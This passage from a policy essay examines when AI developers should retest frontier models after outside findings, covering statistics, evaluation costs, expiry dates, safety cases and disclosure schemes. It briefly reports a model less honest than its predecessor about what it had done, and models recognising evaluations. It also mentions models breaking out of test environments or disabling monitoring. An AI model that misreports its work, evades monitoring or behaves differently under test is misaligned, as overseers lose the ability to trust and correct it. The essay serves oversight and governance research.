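In the running example, an outside team's tools raise a model's score from 20% to 45%. If the suite has 20 tasks, the model solved 4 before and 9 afterwards, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.18. With the same scores on 100 tasks, the p-value is below 0.001. Testing on more tasks can show whether the gain is real. Whether the gain justifies a retest depends on how close it brings the model to the threshold.

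If the developer's next risk tier is at 60%, as in the EU version of the example, it might see a 15% chance that better tools or more tokens would take the model past the tier. It should then retest the model and restrict it in the meantime. If the tier is at 90%, the developer might put the chance at 2%, and a full retest would not be worthwhile. A quicker check that cost 0.5 would be worth running once the chance reached about 1.8%, if it were as accurate as the full retest. This is a reason to start with a quick check and continue only if the result is worrying, as the NRC did when it screened reactors for earthquake risk.

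The value of p should also depend on how the team got its result. If it spent an afternoon adapting a free toolkit, a determined attacker could probably get far beyond 45%. If several expert teams worked for months and all stopped near 45%, the chance of reaching 60% soon is lower.

### Which tests to repeat

A finding about a model's hacking ability most directly affects the hacking tests and the safeguards the developer chose based on them. It also affects any conclusion that assumed the model was a poor hacker, such as that it could not break out of a test environment or switch off its monitoring. The developer may be able to revise those conclusions using the new scores, without running more tests.

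Results on other dangers, such as biological weapons, usually remain valid unless the old hacking score was low for a reason that also applies to those tests. For example, the developer may have tested an early checkpoint, used faulty test software, or given the model too few tokens across the whole evaluation. A developer that tested an early checkpoint has to recheck everything, because none of its results come from the model people use. Deciding what to recheck after a token shortage takes more judgement, because the shortage distorts some results much more than others.

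Too small a token budget affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week of work needs billions. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A developer that discovers its budget was too small should therefore rerun the longest tasks first, and can often keep its results for the short ones.

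The effect also depends on how large the old budget was. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the usual budget for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. Raising the budget for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 points.

An evaluation suite may be insensitive to one weakness in elicitation but sensitive to another. Scores on HealthBench barely rose with more tokens, but the share of answers that reached a set standard rose by about 14 points when models could submit several answers and testers counted the best one. Even if one change to the set-up leaves a developer's medical results unaltered, the developer still needs to check them for the particular weakness that the finding exposed.

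A practical way to do this is to rerun a few tasks from each of the other suites several times with the improved set-up, preferably tasks the model nearly solved. If scores rise only on hacking, the developer can limit the retest to hacking. If they also rise in unrelated areas, the old elicitation was probably poor throughout, and the developer should repeat the whole evaluation. A small sample can miss a moderate gain, so a flat result is weaker evidence than a rise, and the developer should use larger samples for the most serious dangers.

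### What evaluations cost

Computing costs are rarely a good reason for a large developer to avoid a partial retest. In AISI's hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the most expensive attempt cost less than $60. Attempts at The Last Ones had twice that limit, but even if each cost $120, the 84 needed to compare the two checkpoints properly would cost about $10,000. A newer model may be more expensive to run, but the total would still be small for a company whose model might be able to take over a business network.

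Broad evaluations cost more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) describes 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Running them in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, calculates that running everything eight times to get reliable results would cost about $320,000. That would be less than 1% of the cost of training a frontier model, which the article puts at $50 million to $100 million.

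Developers can save money by running only some of the tasks. According to the same article, researchers have cut the cost of simple question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents that work through long tasks, the best general method cuts the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. It selects tasks that past attempts solved 30% to 70% of the time. That suits a leaderboard but is risky for a safety evaluation, because it leaves out tasks that every earlier model failed, and the first success on one of those may be the most important result.

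Expert time and calendar time limit retesting more than computing costs do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that developers can't run evaluations constantly, and that cost or ethics may rule out testing a danger from start to finish. Nobody can ethically check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, so testers use substitutes such as questions about how to make a pathogen. Trials that measure how much a model helps people also need participants and supervision, so buying more computers doesn't speed them up. METR's one to two weeks for a time-horizon estimate and the EU Code's 20 business days for a full evaluation reflect the burden better than the price of tokens does. A narrow retest helps mainly because specialists finish sooner and can move on to the next finding.

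A university group that wanted to check a developer's claim with repeated runs could exhaust its budget on a single model. Running one agent through GAIA, a benchmark of general tasks for AI assistants, can cost $2,829, and a full run of PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce published research, costs about $9,500. Developers could reduce the cost to outsiders by sharing detailed logs in a common format, as *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends. Outsiders could then spend their money on new tools and larger token budgets instead of repeating the developer's original test.

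## Proposals for a general duty to update evaluations

No US law requires a developer to retest a model just because of an outsider's finding, and the EU Code lets the developer first judge whether the finding is material. Researchers and AI companies have proposed, or already use, several designs that could form part of a broader duty. These designs differ mainly in what triggers a new evaluation, and each fails to cover some kinds of findings.

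### Expiry dates for results

The simplest design gives every evaluation result a date after which the developer may no longer rely on it. A few companies already come close to this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies as of December 2025. Nine specified when or how often the company would evaluate its models, while those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not. The table shows five of the nine.

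| Company | When it evaluates | Would this cover an unchanged model? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | During and after pre-training, before deployment, and at least every six months | Yes |
| Naver | Every three months as a goal, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold | Yes |
| G42 | Throughout the model's life, starting with cheap benchmarks | Probably |
| Amazon | During training, before deployment, and before major updates to deployed models | Not clearly |
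| Magic | After a model passes 50% on a coding benchmark, and before it releases a model that exceeds the coding frontier | No |

Microsoft repeats its screening of models every six months to detect capability gains from fine-tuning and tools. Models that show frontier capabilities in the screening get a deeper assessment.

G42 also saves work by comparing its model with other companies' models. If its model scores lower on public benchmarks than one that is definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. As with the EU Code's reference models, a later finding about the other model can undermine that presumption, so G42 would have to keep following research on that model.

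If evaluation results expire on a set date, nobody has to judge whether a new finding is material, because the developer must repeat the test anyway. Lawmakers would still have to decide what happens if a result expires before the new one is ready. A strict rule would require the developer to restrict the model until the new result was ready. This would encourage developers to retest on time, but people might lose access to a useful model only because the testers were busy.

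The right interval depends on how fast the safety margin shrinks. If better tools typically add 5 points a month to a hacking score, a margin of 20 points lasts four months. In the running example, an outside team's tools raised the score from 20% to 45% in two months. At that pace, the margin would last about seven weeks, so a six-month expiry date would come far too late. An expiry date therefore works best as a backstop to a rule triggered by new evidence.

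### Linking each safety claim to an indicator

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In a *dynamic* safety case, the developer also links each claim to an indicator that it keeps monitoring. If an indicator passes its limit, the developer can see which claims to revisit.

Suppose the developer in the running example bases its safety case on two claims. The first is that attackers cannot get the model to score above 40% on the hacking suite with any tools available to them. The second is that the model's filters block at least 95% of hacking requests from people who try to get around them. The developer checks the first claim by rerunning the suite every month with the best public tools and recording outside results. It checks the second by attacking the filters every week.

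The outside team's 45% result disproves the first claim, so the developer can no longer conclude that the model is acceptably safe. The filters still block as many requests as before, but the developer may have settled for 95% because it thought the few requests that got through would reach a model that was bad at hacking. If it recorded that assumption in the safety case, it would know to review the 95% figure as well. It would then rerun the hacking suite with the new tools and work out how strong the filters now need to be. It would not need to repeat its biology tests unless they relied on the same assumption.

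The developer can also specify interim measures for each indicator. For example, a score of 35% might trigger a retest, and a score of 40% might lower the token limit until the retest is complete. This goes further than the EU Code, under which developers only state in advance what would undermine their conclusions. But unless a regulator approves the thresholds, the developer still decides what is material, although it does so earlier.

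Developers can only monitor dangers they have thought of. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an indicator for unauthorised internet access would have shown OpenAI the danger, but one based on scores on hacking tests might have shown nothing unusual.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Under the FDA's predetermined change control plans, a device maker gets approval for future updates and the tests they must pass. These plans could be adapted for frontier models. A developer might list a better memory system, a higher token limit and further rounds of fine-tuning in its plan. It could release each one without a new review if the model's hacking score stayed below 35% and its safeguards worked as well as before. If the developer wanted to build the outside team's tools into its product, the score of 45% would break the first condition, and the update would need a full assessment before release.

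Such a plan suits a company that updates its models every few weeks. It also gives the company a commercial reason to test, because it can't release the update without testing. But, like the FDA's rule on device changes, it would require no testing if only outsiders used the new tools.

A plan is also harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a medical device. Software that guides ultrasound imaging performs one task, so its maker can list most of the ways an update could go wrong. Better memory might help a language model with software, biology and deception at once, so the plan would need screening tests for every serious danger. Someone outside the company would also have to approve the plan, because otherwise the developer could choose conditions that any likely update would meet.

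### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should document their safety arguments before continuing a frontier RL run, which would start the duty much earlier. According to thezvi's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines would require the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve a run. Staff would record their objections beforehand, and the company would need to be able to pause the run or return to an earlier version of the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that a monitoring alert could pause a run automatically.

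The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment, so a discovery about a released model would not start the process. thezvi also wants the board and technical staff to give approval, so that the decision isn't left to one level of management. This would help most when a finding is ambiguous, since three executives who want a run to finish may all interpret it the same way.

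thezvi has another suggestion that bears directly on triggers. An attempt by a model to do something forbidden should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is sensible, because a blocked attempt reveals as much about the model as a successful one. California's law mostly waits for actual harm.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases. Its internal safety group "may" review decisions about whether a model has sufficient protections, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That wording lets OpenAI decide which findings go to the group and the committee.

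On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* extended the idea to the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models passed each capability threshold in a series. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

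To measure capability, OpenAI suggests *perplexity* alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to each of the N tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, while one that gave each a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

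Perplexity would be a poor trigger for re-evaluation. The outside team's tools don't change how well the model predicts ordinary text, so its perplexity would be the same at 20% and at 45%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders can't verify the published figures because OpenAI calculated them with internal code. The company also didn't specify how anyone would enforce the thresholds. The other evaluations would have to catch most of the findings that matter here.

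### Getting outside findings to people who can act

In the running example, the outside team has evidence but no power to act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a system for reporting such evidence. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately before publishing it.

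The proposal has three roles. *Finders*, who discover a dangerous capability, may be the developer's staff, hired evaluators, independent researchers or government testers. They report to the developer and to a *coordinator*, ideally a government office, which decides how serious the report is and who should deal with it. *Defenders*, who can reduce the danger, include government agencies, AI companies and businesses such as DNA synthesis firms.

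The paper describes a scenario in which a company discovers, partway through training, that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA verifies the result itself and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security and limits deployment. Agencies then use the model to find and fix flaws. When a hostile state develops a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

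Under this scheme, the coordinator makes the initial judgement about whether a finding is material, and an agency repeats the evaluation that produced it. Other companies are also expected to check whether their models pose the same danger. But the scheme is mainly a way to share information, so a separate rule would have to specify what the developer must retest and by when.

Independent researchers would benefit most from the recommendation that developers set up clear procedures for receiving their reports, modelled on those for reporting software flaws. Ideally, a procedure would set a deadline for the developer's response and protect researchers who break the company's usage rules in good faith. Without such protection, the outside team might not report its 45% result.

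The scheme depends on a clear definition of a dangerous capability, but many of the experts said that existing definitions were too vague. According to the paper, vague definitions might lead companies to report too much, to avoid liability for staying silent, or too little, for fear that a report would fall outside legal protections. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. That body could agree on a definition, though its founders would be among the companies bound by it.

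The proposal also assumed that Congress would build on a 2023 executive order that made developers report some test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a new scheme would need a different legal basis.

### Evaluators inside the company

The Decoder reports that Dario Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated R&D, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026) that OpenAI also wanted mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities.

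The power to withdraw a model matters more for re-evaluation than inspection before release, because many findings come after release. But an agency can use that power only if it learns of the findings. Embedded evaluators, which Amodei has also proposed, are outside testers who work inside a company and could report findings to the agency. They could read test logs as they appeared and try new tools on a model without waiting for the developer to do so.

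METR and Redwood's reviews at OpenAI suggest that this kind of access can uncover problems, but the investigators had no power under those reviews to order a retest. To support a duty to re-evaluate, evaluators would need the right to report a material finding directly to a regulator, and preferably to have a run paused while someone checks the finding.

### The incentive not to look

A duty triggered by a finding raises the expected cost of looking for one. Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance that a new harness would reveal a material capability gain. Trying the harness costs 1 unit, and confirming a gain costs another 10 units in retests and restrictions. The expected cost of looking is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units.

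If the developer doesn't look and there is a gain, outsiders discover it with probability q. The developer then pays the 10 plus any penalty P for not having looked, so its expected cost is 0.3q(10 + P). Without a penalty, this is at most 3, even if outsiders are certain to find the gain, so the developer saves money by not looking.

A penalty can reverse this. Looking becomes cheaper once the penalty exceeds about 17 if q is 50%, or about 5 if q is 90%. The numbers are invented and leave out harm to the public and the developer's own wish to avoid a disaster, but the example shows that better outside research reduces the penalty a law would need.

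Disclosure schemes can make it more likely that new capabilities are discovered and reported, though *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found that many kinds of finders have reasons not to report, so a reporting channel may achieve little by itself. Embedded evaluators help more because they can look for new capabilities themselves. An expiry date on evaluations forces the developer to retest but lets it decide how hard to try, so it needs a standard for elicitation. A dynamic safety case helps least if the developer chooses its own indicators, since it can leave out the ones most likely to reveal problems.

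Companies sometimes investigate without being forced to. Anthropic, for example, searched its transcripts in July, though it began only after OpenAI's disclosure.

### Scarce staff and routine reports

Frequent retesting can take people away from better work, which is why Anthropic gave up its three-month interval. In the summer, OpenAI's stricter security standards took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed its frontier research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Most of that work and delay came from making research systems safer rather than from testing, but dangerous models need such systems before anyone can retest them.

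This is a good objection to repeating everything on a fixed date. It has less force against a dynamic safety case, which shows the developer which tests to repeat, or against a screen that takes few resources, like Microsoft's. Change plans also save time, because reviewers approve a whole series of updates at once. Disclosure schemes move some of the work to the coordinator, who may receive too many reports. The disclosure paper cites the trouble that CyberTipline, a US service that receives reports of child sexual abuse material, has had managing its reports.

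Reports can also become a formality. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's promise under EU rules to reassess, at least every six months, whether to update the reports on its most capable models. A company could keep such a promise with a short note saying that nothing important had changed. The note would be more useful if the company had to list the outside results it had considered, the tools it had tried, and the score that would have changed its conclusion. An auditor could check each of these, and a developer with nothing new to report could write them down in an afternoon.

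### When the old tests are too weak

Some of the experts interviewed for the disclosure paper thought existing evaluations could not capture the risks that worried them most. They also said a test written for one company's model may not transfer easily to another's. If they are right, repeating the tests may only produce the same false reassurance.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, and added safeguards before restoring limited access. Repeating the old evaluations would probably have missed the same problems, so a duty should require developers to update their tests after a finding, not just repeat them.

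Repeating tests is still useful when the model changes. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because tests showed it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, according to the company's head of safety systems, whom thezvi quotes.

A test can also stop working because models learn to recognise it. The Indian Express reports that under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track this recognition and set a level of it that blocks further progress. The same measurement could serve as a trigger after release. If a model often recognises the hacking tests, the developer should stop relying on the model's low scores, even if nobody has found a new capability. Until the developer has a better test, it would have to base restrictions on other evidence, such as incidents and the results of similar models.
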